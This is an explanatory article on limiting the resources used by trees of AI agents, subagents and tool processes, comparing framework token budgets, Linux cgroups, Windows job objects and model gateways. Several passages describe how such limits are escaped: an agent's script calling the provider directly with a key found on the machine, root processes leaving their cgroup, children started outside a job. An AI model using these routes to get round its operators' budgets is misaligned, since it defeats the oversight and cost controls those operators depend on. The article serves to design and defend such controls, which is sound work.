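# Resource accounting across recursively spawned agents and tool processes

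## Why a limit on one agent does not limit what it starts

Resource accounting for AI agents means recording what an agent consumes and comparing the running total with a limit. A single counter is enough for an agent that works alone. If the agent can start other agents and programs, however, those also consume resources and can start more of their own. An operator who counts only the first agent's consumption may then miss most of the total.

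### How one request grows into a tree

A language model reads and writes text in small chunks called tokens. A short English word is often one token, and providers commonly charge for their models by the token. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a computer command, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again.

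Every turn of this loop uses tokens, and later turns usually use more than early ones because the model has to read the whole history again before it chooses what to do next. If the history grows by 1,000 tokens a turn, the model has read 55,000 tokens after ten turns, although the history is only 10,000 tokens long. Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but that text still passes through the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats.

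Some of an agent's actions start things that consume resources themselves. An agent can start a subagent, which is another agent with its own context (the text its model receives as input) and its own model calls. It can also start a tool process, which is an ordinary operating-system process such as a test suite or a script the agent has just written. The first agent, called the root agent, and every subagent and tool process it starts, directly or indirectly, form an execution tree.

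Anthropic's research feature shows how fast a tree of agents can grow. When a user asks one question, a lead agent plans the work and starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent uses three or more tools at once, so nine to fifteen or more tool operations may be running within moments. Anthropic estimated that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as chats. Early versions of the feature sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. The engineers responded mainly by adding rules of thumb to the prompts (one agent and three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding, more than ten subagents for complex research), but a model may not follow them.

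Those figures date from June 2025, and delegation has since become a standard feature of coding agents. *Spine* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex can start child sessions and that Anthropic's Claude Code can call subagents from a program. In what Anthropic's documentation calls "dynamic workflows", Claude writes this program itself, as a script that a separate runtime executes in the background. The script directs many subagents, for instance to migrate 500 files. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, reports that a single run can use up to a thousand copies of the agent.

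Scripts matter for accounting because they bypass limits on the model's own turns. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write a script to start one subagent for each entry in a long document, including one document with 1,772 entries. Model providers cap how many tools a model can call in one turn, but the script runs in its own process, where the cap does not apply. The paper describes the method as scaling to thousands of subagents, each of which can also write such a script. The parent agent receives only what the script prints at the end and does not see the calls in between. The experimenters themselves did not record exact token use for their GPT-5 runs.

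### What a tree consumes

Tokens are only one of the things a tree uses up, and the others behave differently.

| Resource | How to count it | What happens to it when the work ends |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Tokens that models read and write | Gone |
| Money | Dollars or another currency | Gone |
| Model calls and tool calls | Number of calls | Gone |
| Processor time | Seconds of processor work | Gone, though the processor is free for other work |
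| Memory | Bytes in use at one moment | Returns to the machine |
| Processes | Number alive at one moment | The places become free |
| Elapsed time | Seconds on the clock | Gone |
| External effects | Payments, messages, deletions | They remain, and some are irreversible |

No row can stand in for the others. A test suite may keep a processor busy for an hour without using any tokens. The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts. Mint cites a cloud-cost specialist who says that Anthropic's Sonnet model can in some cases cost a twentieth of what its Opus model does. Resources also add up differently across a tree. Three subagents running in parallel for ten minutes use ten minutes of elapsed time in total, but their tokens and processor time must be summed.

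A budget, the total that one tree may consume, can have several parts. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives an example with 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of the loop and 5 dollars of external cost. The run ends when it reaches any one of these limits. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides budgets into internal ones, for the agent's own computation, and external ones, for its actions. External effects need separate budgets because their size has no fixed relation to the computation behind them. For example, an agent might use 200 tokens on a tool call that pays a bill of 10,000 dollars.

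### Why people want such limits

Cost is the obvious reason. Uber said in April 2026 that it had spent its annual AI budget in four months, and it has since limited employees to $1,500 worth of tokens a month for each coding tool, according to Mint. Mint also mentions agents that build other agents as one source of rising bills. Smaller deployments have the same trouble. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from public issue trackers.

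Another reason is that a tree shares its computer with other programs. If it fills the memory or takes every processor, those programs slow down or fail, no matter who pays for the tokens. According to the website Inventive HQ, the research preview of dynamic workflows allows at most 16 agents at a time, and fewer on machines with few processor cores, to protect local resources.

Limits can also bound how much a deployed agent can plan and do when nobody is watching each step. Some evidence suggests that tokens are a usable measure of this. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, so an agent with fewer tokens would probably find less. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) builds this kind of bound into an agent's search procedure. The agent starts with separate fixed allowances of tool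 calls and output tokens, and each step subtracts what it uses.

Tokens are only loosely linked to ability, though. Anthropic also found that performance improved more from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget. An operator who keeps the same token cap through a model upgrade may therefore allow much more work. A damaging action can also use few tokens, so an operator who wants to limit actions has to count them.

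### Cumulative, rate and concurrency limits

A cumulative limit caps the total ever used. A prepaid phone card works this way because calls stop when the credit runs out, however slowly the owner spent it.

A rate limit caps use per unit of time. For example, Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Apple limits its engineers to 200 dollars' worth of tokens a day each. An engineer who reaches that limit on 250 working days spends 50,000 dollars in a year without exceeding it.

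A concurrency limit caps the amount in use at one moment. A car park with 50 spaces can still serve thousands of cars in a week. Such a limit suits memory and processes, which become available again when whatever is using them finishes.

Used tokens and spent money can't be recovered, so they need a cumulative limit. A rate limit of 10,000 tokens a minute still permits 14.4 million tokens a day, and a concurrency limit of 16 agents permits any number of agents one after another. For dynamic workflows, Inventive HQ lists both that concurrency limit and a limit of 1,000 agents in total per run, which guards against runaway loops. The second limit is cumulative, but it counts agents rather than tokens, and agents may differ enormously in token use.

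### A tree that uses eight times its limit

Suppose an operator gives a root agent a cumulative limit of 100,000 tokens. The root starts three subagents, A, B and C, and the software gives each its own limit of 100,000 tokens, counted from zero. Subagent B then writes and runs a script that makes 200 model calls of 2,000 tokens each.

| Member of the tree | Its cap | Tokens it can use |
|---|---|---|
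| Root agent | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Subagent A | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Subagent B | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Subagent C | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| B's script | None | 400,000 |
| Whole tree | None | 800,000 |

The stated limit was 100,000 tokens, but the tree can use 800,000. All four agents stay within their caps, and the root's counter never passes 100,000.

The counters are part of the software that runs the agents' loops, and they increase only when that software calls a model. B's script is a separate process that calls the model provider directly, using an access key available on the machine, so its model calls are not counted. For the script, the software records only one tool call and whatever text the script prints.

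Fresh caps raise the limit from 100,000 to 400,000 tokens, provided the agents start no more subagents. If they do, the limit grows with the depth and breadth of the tree. An uncounted script is worse because it removes the limit altogether. If B had written 2,000 calls into the script instead of 200, the tree would have used 4.4 million tokens with every cap still in force.

### Who pays, when, in what unit, and what happens at zero

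Any limit on a whole tree must specify who is charged for each use, when, in what unit, and what happens when the balance reaches zero. Existing systems differ quite a lot on these points.

In the running example, only an agent's own usage counts against its limit. Pydantic's *Subagents*, the documentation for a Python toolkit for building agents, describes the opposite default, in which parent and subagents share one count, so a limit on the top-level run also covers the agents below it. Developers can turn this sharing off. They can also give one subagent its own limit, but that subagent's tokens then no longer count toward the parent's total. Developers who write the delegation by hand have to pass the parent's count along themselves, as Pydantic's *Multi-Agent Patterns* advises, and if they forget that argument, the subagent's usage is counted separately. None of this would cover B's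 script, because the script never reads or updates the shared count.

Even a user who only wants the total token count may not get it. In *In SDK , sub agent token calculation*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, Aadhithya_Manivannan asked why the usage figure at the end of a run left out the subagents. The reply confirmed that the figure covers only the main conversation, although Cursor bills the subagents' tokens as normal. The full total was available through a separate administrative interface. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them had iteration caps, timeouts, and at least partial token limits, but none had a rule that kept the budgets of delegated agents within the parent's. They were arguing for their own framework, and their comparison did not include Pydantic's.

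Nobody knows exactly how many tokens a model call will use until it ends. If software deducts tokens from an agent's budget only after each call, the agent can exceed its limit before the software refuses the next call. For example, an agent that has used 99,000 of its 100,000 tokens and makes a 5,000-token call finishes at 104,000. Deducting tokens beforehand prevents this only if the software can set a reliable upper bound on how many the call will use. *Concordat* (2026), a programming library for agents, deducts the tokens for each response after it arrives but also caps the length of the next response at the number of tokens remaining.

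How much usage a limit covers depends on the unit it counts. The token budgets in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) count only the agent's own output, not the task description or the replies from its environment. That is reasonable for training an agent to be concise, but a cost limit that counted this way would miss most of the 55,000 tokens of rereading in the ten-turn example above. Counting workers is no more reliable. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a worker is one model call on text problems but a whole agent that makes many calls on ProgramBench, so ten workers can mean ten calls or several hundred. *Concordat* counts tokens, tool calls and dollars side by side, but its software has no data on model prices and relies on the application to enter the dollar amounts.

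In *Concordat*, a run stops when any limited amount runs out. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, the system tells an agent to finish once it has used nine tenths of its allowance. If the agent doesn't finish in time, the system submits the latest worker's output, whatever its quality. In Pydantic, a subagent that reaches its own limit ends with a message to its parent, which can then decide what to do, but exhausting the shared budget stops the entire run. In the running example, an agent that reaches its limit stops making model calls, but no other agent is affected. The root can reach its cap and halt while A, B and C continue, and B's script has no balance that could run out.

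## How operating systems charge a tree of processes

Operating system designers faced this problem decades before anyone built an AI agent, because any program can start other programs. Linux and Windows can both track the total resource use of a tree of processes. An agent's tool processes are ordinary processes, so an operator can apply these mechanisms to them directly.

### Fork, inheritance and the fork bomb

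The kernel is the central part of an operating system and divides the processor and memory among running programs. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, a process starts another by calling a kernel function named fork, which makes a near-exact copy of the caller. The original is the parent and the copy is the child. The two run separately, each with its own memory, and the child often goes on to load a different program, such as a test suite.

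A child process inherits its parent's resource limits and keeps them when it loads another program, according to *getrlimit(2)* in the Linux man-pages. It does not inherit the parent's usage. Its processor-time counters start at zero, according to Courier MTA's copy of the *fork* manual page.

A child process can also call fork, so a very short program can exhaust a computer's resources. If the program only calls fork in a loop, every copy runs the same loop and the number of processes doubles each round. One process becomes 1,024 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty. At a hundredth of a second per round, twenty rounds would take a fifth of a second, although a real machine would slow down or run out of room before then. Programmers call such a program a fork bomb. A program of this kind, called RABBITS, reportedly ran on a Burroughs 5500 at the University of Washington in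 1969.

A fork bomb uses up both processor time and slots in the kernel's process table, which has a fixed size. Once the table is full, no new process can start, including the command that would stop the bomb. An agent could write a fork bomb by accident, for instance a build script that runs itself twice.

### Why the older Unix limits do not bound a tree

Unix-like systems have long had per-process resource limits. Each has a soft value, which the kernel enforces, and a hard value, which is the ceiling for the soft one. An ordinary process can lower its hard limit but can't raise it again, so hard limits can only stay the same or tighten from one generation to the next. However, most of these limits apply to each process separately, so they don't cap the total resources a tree uses.

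RLIMIT_NPROC caps the number of processes, but it counts every process that belongs to the same user, including those outside the agent's tree. If a developer runs an agent under her own account with a limit of 500, and her browser and editor are already running 450 processes, the agent's tree can add 50. If she closes the browser and the count drops to 150, the same tree can add 350. Two agents under one account also share the same limit. An operator could avoid this by creating a separate user account for each tree, but the kernel doesn't enforce the limit on processes that run as root, the administrator account, so this wouldn't constrain an agent whose tools run as root.

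RLIMIT_CPU caps the processor time of a single process, in seconds. At the soft limit, the kernel sends a signal that ends the process by default, though a program can catch the signal and continue. At the hard limit, the kernel kills the process. Each child inherits the limit, but its counter starts at zero. With a limit of 60 seconds, a process and its 100 children can therefore use a total of 6,060 seconds, or 101 minutes.

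Adding a limit on the number of processes doesn't fix this. A process can run for 50 seconds, start one child and exit, and the child can do the same. At most two processes are alive at once and none reaches 60 seconds, but the chain can continue for as long as the machine runs. Giving each subagent a fresh cap, as in the running example, has the same flaw.

On Unisys mainframes, a child task receives only what remains of its parent's allowance, according to Unisys' *Setting Resource Limits*. If the parent may use 100 units of processor time and has used 75, the child gets 25. When the child ends, the system adds its usage to the job's total. If that total is over the limit, the system ends the job and every process in it.

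This stops a chain of processes from exceeding the limit, but children running in parallel still can. Suppose a parent with 25 units left starts four children at once. Starting a child doesn't reduce the parent's balance, so each child gets 25 units and together they can use 100. The system adds a child's usage to the job only when that child ends, and by then the others may have used up their allowances too.

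### Cgroups: one account for a whole group

Linux can now count and limit the resource use of a group of processes together. Such a group is called a cgroup, short for control group. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation of the current version, describes how cgroups form a tree. Every process belongs to exactly one cgroup. Administrators manage cgroups as folders. Creating a folder inside another creates a child group, and writing a number to a file in that folder sets a limit.

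A new process starts in the group its parent belongs to at the moment of the fork. It stays there when it loads another program or when its parent exits, so the group includes all later generations without anybody listing them. If an operator moves a process to another group after it has started children, those children stay in the old group. The operator should therefore put the first process in its group before that process starts any children.

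A group's counters include everything in the groups below it. Each use therefore counts against the group where it happens and against all of that group's ancestors, which is hierarchical charging. For a fork, the procedure amounts to this:

1. The kernel looks up the group of the process that called fork.
2. It adds one to the process count of that group and of every group above it.
3. If any of the new counts is over its group's limit, the kernel takes the additions back and the fork fails.
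4. Otherwise the child starts in its parent's group. After it exits, the kernel subtracts one from the same counts.

Every ancestor must have room for a charge, so a limit near the top of the tree holds however deep the tree grows. A group further down can have a tighter limit, but a looser one has no effect. New groups have no limit of their own by default, which is safe as long as some ancestor has one.

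### A fork request in three nested groups

Suppose an operator creates a cgroup for the whole execution tree, a cgroup inside it for everything subagent B starts, and a cgroup inside that for B's script. The operator sets pids.max, the file that limits the number of processes, to 100 for the tree, 40 for B and 60 for the script. B's own loop runs in a separate cgroup next to the script's, because a cgroup that distributes memory among child cgroups cannot contain processes of its own. The loop's cgroup has five processes throughout.

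| Group | pids.max | Processes before request 1 | Before request 2 | Before request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tree | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Subagent B | 40 | 30 | 40 | 38 |
| B's script | 60 | 25 | 35 | 33 |
| Result of the fork | | Succeeds | Fails at B's limit | Fails at the tree's limit |

At request 1, all three groups have room. The fork succeeds and the counts become 26, 31 and 81.

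By request 2, the script has started ten more processes. Its own limit of 60 would allow another 25, but B's group is already at its limit of 40, so the fork fails and no count changes. The script's limit never matters in this example because B's limit is lower.

Before request 3, two of the script's processes exit and the other agents start twelve. B's group now has room for two more processes, but the tree as a whole has room for none, so the fork fails again. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* describes the rule as following the most stringent limit in the hierarchy. In practice, the limit that stops a fork is the one with no room left, even if another limit is smaller.

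Request 3 also shows that a limit is not a guarantee. If A, B and C each had a limit of 40, the limits would add up to 120 in a tree that can hold 100. Linux allows this, and Heo calls it over-committing. It lets subagents use places that would otherwise sit idle, but a subagent can be refused a place before it reaches its own limit because the others have filled the tree. For some resources, cgroups have allocations instead of limits, and the kernel rejects allocations to children that add up to more than the parent has.

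If B's script turned into a fork bomb, it would stop growing at 35 processes. The tree and the rest of the machine would keep their remaining process slots, but the 35 processes would go on calling fork and using processor time until someone killed the group.

Linux counts threads as well as processes towards an agent's pids.max limit, so a test program with 16 threads uses 16 of the allowed total. A fork that would exceed the limit fails with the error EAGAIN, but the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)* lists four separate limits that produce this error, including RLIMIT_NPROC and pids.max. To see whether pids.max was the cause, an operator can check the group's event file, which counts how often that limit has stopped a fork.

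### Limits on memory and processor time

The file memory.max caps the total memory that a group and its descendants can use. The total includes the programs' own data, files the kernel has cached in memory, and some of the kernel's own records. When a group reaches the limit, the kernel first tries to free some of its memory, for instance by dropping cached files. If that fails, the kernel kills a process in the group but none outside it, so one subagent's runaway script can't get another subagent's test suite killed if the two are in separate groups with their own limits. An operator can also set the kernel to kill every process in the group together, to avoid leaving half a job running.

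Memory use can still go over memory.max for a short time, and Heo calls the tracking "not completely water-tight". A gentler control, memory.high, slows a group's processes instead of killing them, which gives a supervising program time to grant more memory or end the work.

The file cpu.max contains two numbers, a quota and a period, both in microseconds. The setting "200000 100000" allows 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, or two processors running continuously. A group that uses up its quota has to wait for the next period, when it gets the full quota again. A group with this setting can therefore use 48 hours of processor time every day.

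Cgroups have no setting that limits total processor time. An operator who wants such a limit needs a supervisor, a separate program that periodically reads the group's usage and stops the group when the total is too high. The usage figure is in a file called cpu.stat and covers all descendants. The supervisor should run outside the group so that the group's limits can't slow it down.

How far a group can overshoot its processor-time budget depends on cpu.max, which limits the rate of use. Suppose the budget is one hour and the supervisor reads the counter every ten seconds. A group limited to two processors can overshoot by at most 20 seconds, plus whatever it uses while the supervisor is stopping it. On a 64-processor machine without a cpu.max setting, the group could use 640 seconds between readings. The rate limit doesn't cap total use, but it lets the supervisor enforce a cap much more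 precisely. However, cpu.max does not limit real-time processes, which the kernel runs ahead of normal ones, although their processor time still appears in the usage figure.

The limit in pids.max has a similar gap, since a group with 40 places can run a million short programs one after another.

### Documented exceptions

The kernel refuses any fork that would take a group over its pids.max limit, but an administrator can exceed the limit by moving a process into a full group or by lowering the limit below the current count. A group with a limit of 40 can then have 41 or more members. No process in the group can fork until enough of them have exited to bring the count below 40.

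Memory stays charged to the group that first used it. If a test program loads two gigabytes of data and a supervisor then moves the program to another group, the two gigabytes stay charged to the old group until the program frees them. Heo advises putting each workload in its group once, at the start, and changing the limits later if necessary instead of moving processes.

Charges for shared memory are less predictable. If subagents A and B both read the same large file, the kernel keeps one copy and may charge it to either subagent's group. This makes per-agent memory figures unreliable, but the figure for the whole tree is still right because the charge reaches the tree's group either way. However, if a program outside the tree read the file first, the tree may use it without being charged.

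Linux also fails to charge some disk writes to the group that made them. It usually puts changes to a file in memory first and copies them to disk later. On five file systems, including the widely used ext4, the kernel charges that later copying to a group, though often to the wrong one if several groups write to the same file. On all other file systems, it charges the copying to the root of the hierarchy, which has no limits.

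A new process inherits its group from the process that calls fork. If an agent sends a request to a background service and the service starts a program, that program belongs to the service's group.

### Delegating part of the tree

The operator of a machine may not want to manage every group, and the software that runs the agents can better decide that one test suite needs more memory than another. Cgroups let the operator delegate this work without having to trust the software much. The operator creates a group, sets its limits and gives a less privileged user permission to create groups inside it and put processes in them. The user does not get permission to change the group's own limit files, because those files control how much of the operator's resources the group may take.

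The user can then divide the group into subgroups however they like, nested to any depth, and give each its own limits. No subgroup can exceed the limits the operator set for the whole group. If the operator gives the delegated group 8 gigabytes of memory and the user sets a limit of 20 gigabytes on a subgroup, the subgroup still can't use more than 8. The operator can also cap the number and depth of subgroups, but both are unlimited by default.

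A user might try to escape a group's limits by moving processes to a group with looser ones. To prevent this, the kernel allows a move only if the user has write access to the process lists of both the destination group and the nearest common ancestor of the source and destination. In Heo's example, a user who controls two separate subtrees can't move a process from one to the other, because the subtrees' common ancestor belongs to the operator.

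These checks apply to ordinary users. A process that runs as root and can write to the cgroup files could move itself out of its group or raise the limits. An operator can also confine the agent's software to a cgroup namespace, which restricts its view of the hierarchy. With the right mount option, the kernel then stops the software from moving processes to groups outside that view or changing the limits at its top. With either method, the limits hold only if the agent and its tools can't get administrator rights over the groups that contain them.

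### Windows job objects

On Windows, a job object does roughly what a cgroup does. Microsoft's *Job Objects* explains that a process can't leave a job it has joined, and that its children normally join the same job. Since Windows 8, jobs can contain other jobs. According to Microsoft's *Nested Jobs*, a child process joins every job its parent is in, and each job's usage figures include those of the jobs nested inside it.

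Windows jobs can cap the cumulative processor time of a whole group of processes, which cgroups cannot do. According to Microsoft's *JOBOBJECT_BASIC_LIMIT_INFORMATION structure (winnt.h)*, Windows adds up the processor time of all processes in the job and, by default, ends every one of them if the sum exceeds the limit. A chain of short-lived processes doesn't escape the limit, since the job's usage totals include processes that have already ended, as Microsoft's *JOBOBJECT_BASIC_ACCOUNTING_INFORMATION structure (winnt.h)* specifies.

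A job can use more processor time than its limit suggests. Windows checks the sum periodically, so a job can run past the limit before the next check, just as a cgroup can between two readings by a supervisor. The sum also excludes the time the kernel spends on a process's behalf, such as when reading files. When an operator sets the limit, Windows adds the time that running processes have already used. If a process in the job has used five minutes and the operator sets a limit of one minute, the job can run to six. If the operator later changes other limits without setting a flag that preserves the time limit, the job may get a new allowance.

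An operator can have Windows send a message when a job's time runs out instead of ending the job. Microsoft notes that the system then clears the time limit and the processes can continue. Any further action is up to the program that receives the message, and if it does nothing, the job has no time limit.

Jobs can also limit memory and the number of live processes. In Microsoft's example, a job has a limit of 100 megabytes in total and 10 megabytes for each process, and a request for memory that would exceed either limit fails. If someone adds an outside process to a job already at its process limit, Windows ends that process, whereas Linux would accept it and let the count exceed pids.max.

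Processes have more ways to get outside a group on Windows than on Linux. Two optional settings let child processes start outside the job, one whenever a program requests it and the other automatically. An operator who wants to count the whole tree has to leave both off. Even then, programs started through the administrative interface Win32_Process.Create don't join the job.

Limits also apply less uniformly to nested jobs. Microsoft's list of the limits that a parent job imposes on the jobs inside it includes memory and per-process time, but not the time limit for a whole job or the limit on live processes. It would be safer to set those two limits on the outermost job, whose accounting covers every process below it, and to test them there.

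The main controls on both systems compare as follows.

| Control | What it counts | Kind of limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIMIT_NPROC | A user's live processes and threads | Concurrency, per user | Fork fails |
| RLIMIT_CPU | Processor time of one process | Cumulative, but each child starts at zero | The kernel kills the process |
| pids.max | Live processes and threads in a group | Concurrency | Fork fails |
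| memory.max | Bytes in use in a group | Concurrency | The kernel frees memory or kills a process |
| cpu.max | Processor time of a group in each period | Rate | Processes wait for the next period |
| Windows job time limit | Processor time of a whole job, outside the kernel | Cumulative | Windows ends the job by default |

### What carries over to agents

The kernel puts a child process in its parent's cgroup at the moment of the fork. Neither process has to do anything, so a developer's oversight can't leave the child outside the group. Inherited membership for agents would prevent the mistake that Pydantic's toolkit allows, where a developer forgets to pass the parent's count to a subagent.

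Charging each agent's usage to its ancestors as well would stop the fresh caps in the running example from adding up. If the agents' software had counted each token against both the agent that used it and a tree-wide limit of 100,000, the root, A, B and C could each still have a cap of 100,000, but together they would stop at 100,000 tokens instead of 400,000. The software would still not count what B's script uses.

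The kernel can check a process limit before it allows a fork, because each fork adds exactly one process. This is harder for an agent's model call, whose size isn't known in advance. Most cgroup limits also cap concurrency or rate, while tokens need a limit on cumulative use.

One program can run several subagents at once inside a single process, which the kernel treats as one member of one cgroup. Cgroups can separate the subagents' resource use only if each subagent has its own process.

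The largest gap is that the kernel doesn't count tokens or money. The model usually runs on the provider's computers, so on the agent's machine a call is only a small amount of network traffic followed by a wait. B's script used 400,000 tokens in 200 calls. At roughly four characters a token, that is about 1.6 megabytes of text, less than many photographs, and the script would have spent most of its time idle. A cgroup with strict limits on processes, memory and processor time would not have blocked any of those calls.

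## Putting model calls and launched programs on one account

The model provider records the tokens that B's script used, because it bills for them, but the kernel does not. An operator therefore has to read two ledgers, one for model calls and one for the machine. To charge a whole execution tree, the operator must find all of the tree's entries in both ledgers.

### Two ledgers with nothing in common

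Many organisations send their model calls through a gateway, a service that forwards each call to a provider and returns the answer. LiteLLM is an open-source example. According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, it works out the cost of each call from a table of model prices and adds up spending for each user, team and access key, the secret string a program sends to show that it may use the service.

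The kernel's ledger records processor time, memory and processes by cgroup, while the gateway's ledger records calls by access key, and neither includes the other's identifier. For B's script, the gateway would show 200 calls on some key and the kernel would show a nearly idle process. If all the agents share one key and one cgroup, neither ledger shows that B started the script. An operator could try to match entries by time, but would be guessing when several agents work at once.

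### How to join them

The join needs a label that appears in both ledgers, and a way to stop programs from making model calls without it. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Before the root agent starts, software outside the tree creates an identifier for the run, a cgroup and an access key, and records that the three belong together.
2. Each agent attaches the run's identifier, its own identifier and its parent's to every model call.
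3. The agents' software passes the run's identifier to every program it launches.
4. It puts each tool call in its own cgroup inside the run's cgroup, and notes which agent asked for it.
5. The machine's network rules let programs reach models only through the gateway, and the run's key is the only one they can find.
6. A supervisor adds up the gateway's entries for the key and the kernel's entries for the cgroup.

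Parts of this accounting already exist. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* describes labels that Claude Code attaches to its model calls. Every call carries the session's identifier, a subagent's call also carries the subagent's identifier, and a nested subagent's call also identifies the agent that started it. A gateway can rebuild the tree of agents from these labels. In a feature request on Cursor's forum, *Grouping requests into conversations using an API gateway*, a user mentions similar labels in Codex and OpenCode and asks Cursor to add them. The label names differ between products, so a gateway has to translate them. NVIDIA's *Session IDs* documents a model-serving system, Dynamo, that does this for several coding agents.

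Launched programs are harder to label. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code can put a trace identifier in the environment of every shell command it runs, where the command and its children can read it, but it does not pass on the settings that specify where to send usage reports. A script can therefore have the identifier for its run and still not report its usage. A script that an agent has just written probably contains no reporting code anyway, which is why the fifth step matters most.

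LiteLLM offers two ways to do that step, and they differ in how much they rely on the caller. In *Agent Iteration Budgets*, the caller sends a session identifier with each call, and the gateway keeps a dollar total for that session. The operator can have the gateway refuse calls that lack an identifier, but a script could invent a new one for every call, and each new session would start at zero. The counters also expire after an hour by default, so a long run may get a new budget partway through.

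The other way is to attach the label to the key. LiteLLM's *Setting Tag Budgets* recommends this because every call made with the key then inherits the label, whatever the client sends. agentgateway's *Per-key dollar or token budgets* describes a similar control. Labels from the client are good enough for tracking what each agent spends, but a limit should be tied to the key.

### B's script with a joined account

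Suppose the run's key has a budget of 100,000 tokens, and the four agents have used 61,000 between them when B starts its script. The script makes its calls one at a time, and each call uses 2,000 tokens. After 19 calls the total is 99,000, so the gateway allows a twentieth, which brings it to 101,000. The gateway refuses the twenty-first call and every later one, including calls from the root, A, B and C.

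The script has used 40,000 tokens instead of 400,000, and the tree has used 101,000 instead of 800,000. The tree's last 1,000 tokens went over the limit. LiteLLM's sample error message shows a similar overshoot, with $5.0032 spent against a limit of $5. Parallel calls could overshoot by more.

The script's cgroup has its own counters, so the operator can also see how much of the machine's resources the script used. Its tokens are harder to assign reliably to B. If the script labels its calls as A's, the gateway counts the tokens toward A, although the run's total is still right. A separate key for each agent would help, provided the agents can't read each other's keys.

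### Counting in the client, at the gateway or at the provider

The software that runs the agents, called the client here, has the most detailed information. It can record which agent made a model call and which tool that agent used next. It can also refuse an agent's next call, but not a script's. Its exported reports may be incomplete. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps working if it can't deliver them and by default shows no error. It sends its totals every 60 seconds, so killing the process loses any unsent totals.

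A gateway can refuse a call from any program before the provider does any work on it. But it gets little information about the machine. Claude Code can report how long an agent's latest tool calls took, but these are elapsed times, and the times of parallel calls overlap. A gateway can also fail unnoticed. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that its budgets are not enforced if the gateway runs without a database, so an operator should check that a call over the limit fails.

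Administrators can lock Claude Code to one gateway, and Anthropic says Claude Code then refuses any session pointed elsewhere. The lock does not affect the programs Claude Code launches.

The provider counts every call made with a customer's keys, from any machine, so a cap set with the provider also covers calls that bypass the gateway. But if the cap applies to a whole account, one runaway agent tree can use it up and stop everyone else's work. The cap also doesn't cover calls to other providers' models.

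| Place of the counter | What it can record | What it can refuse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Its agents' tokens, tools and delegation | Its own agents' next calls | Model calls by launched programs |
| Gateway | Every call sent through it, with key and labels | Any such call, before it starts | Processor time, memory, calls by other routes |
| Provider | Every call on the customer's keys | Any such call | Processor time, memory, other providers |

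None of the three counts processor time or memory, so the operator needs the kernel's ledger in every case.

### What coding agents use on the machine

If tokens and machine use rose and fell together, an operator would only need to limit one of them. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do for coding agents. They ran Claude Code on SWE-rebench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. GLM-4.7-Flash, running on the test machine, attempted 111 tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5, running on Anthropic's computers, attempted 33 of the same tasks, for a total of 144 runs. Each run had its own container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs) with no resource limits. The researchers sampled each container's processor and memory use once a second.

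In the first version of the study, from February 2026, operating-system work took 56–74% of end-to-end time. In the current revision it takes 55–60%, and the model's reasoning takes the rest. The drop is mainly in the Haiku runs. Subagent calls made up 47.8% of Haiku's tool time in the first version's figures, which eunomia-dev's *AgentCgroup* reports, and 17.3% in the revision. A subagent spends part of its time on its own model calls, so some of the change may come from classifying that time differently.

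Much of this "operating-system work" is waiting. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total, mostly because the container software prepared images of several gigabytes. That share would probably be much lower in a service that keeps containers ready. Processor use averaged only 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM.

Memory was the scarcer resource. Claude Code itself used a steady 185 megabytes or so. Test suites and installations pushed the total to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, typically for a second or two. The most extreme run, on a medical-imaging library, peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times its average of 264. A fixed limit near that average would have killed the tests, while reserving enough memory for the peak would have left more than 90% of it unused on average.

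Token use had almost no linear relationship with these peaks. eunomia-dev gives a correlation coefficient (r) between output tokens and peak memory of −0.14 for Haiku and +0.02 for GLM, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The Haiku figure is imprecise because it comes from only 33 tasks, and its standard 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.21. The GLM interval runs from −0.17 to 0.21. At the upper end of either interval, token use would account for less than 5% of the variation in peak memory.

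Memory use depends on what a command does. Git commands added 13.5 megabytes on average, while the heavier test runs with Haiku added about 518, although the agent starts both with a short line of text. The number of rounds in the agent's loop did correlate with a task's elapsed time, at 0.57 for Haiku and 0.82 for GLM. The study covers only one agent program and one kind of work, and it did not report how tokens relate to total processor time.

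### A cgroup for each tool call

The researchers also built a controller, AgentCgroup, based on these findings. Most of the tools the agents used were shell commands, so a wrapper program replaces the shell. When the agent runs a command, the wrapper creates a temporary cgroup inside the agent's own and moves the command into it. When the command ends, the wrapper records its peak memory and duration and deletes the cgroup. The agent's software needs no changes. A test suite can hit its own memory limit without the kernel killing the agent that started it.

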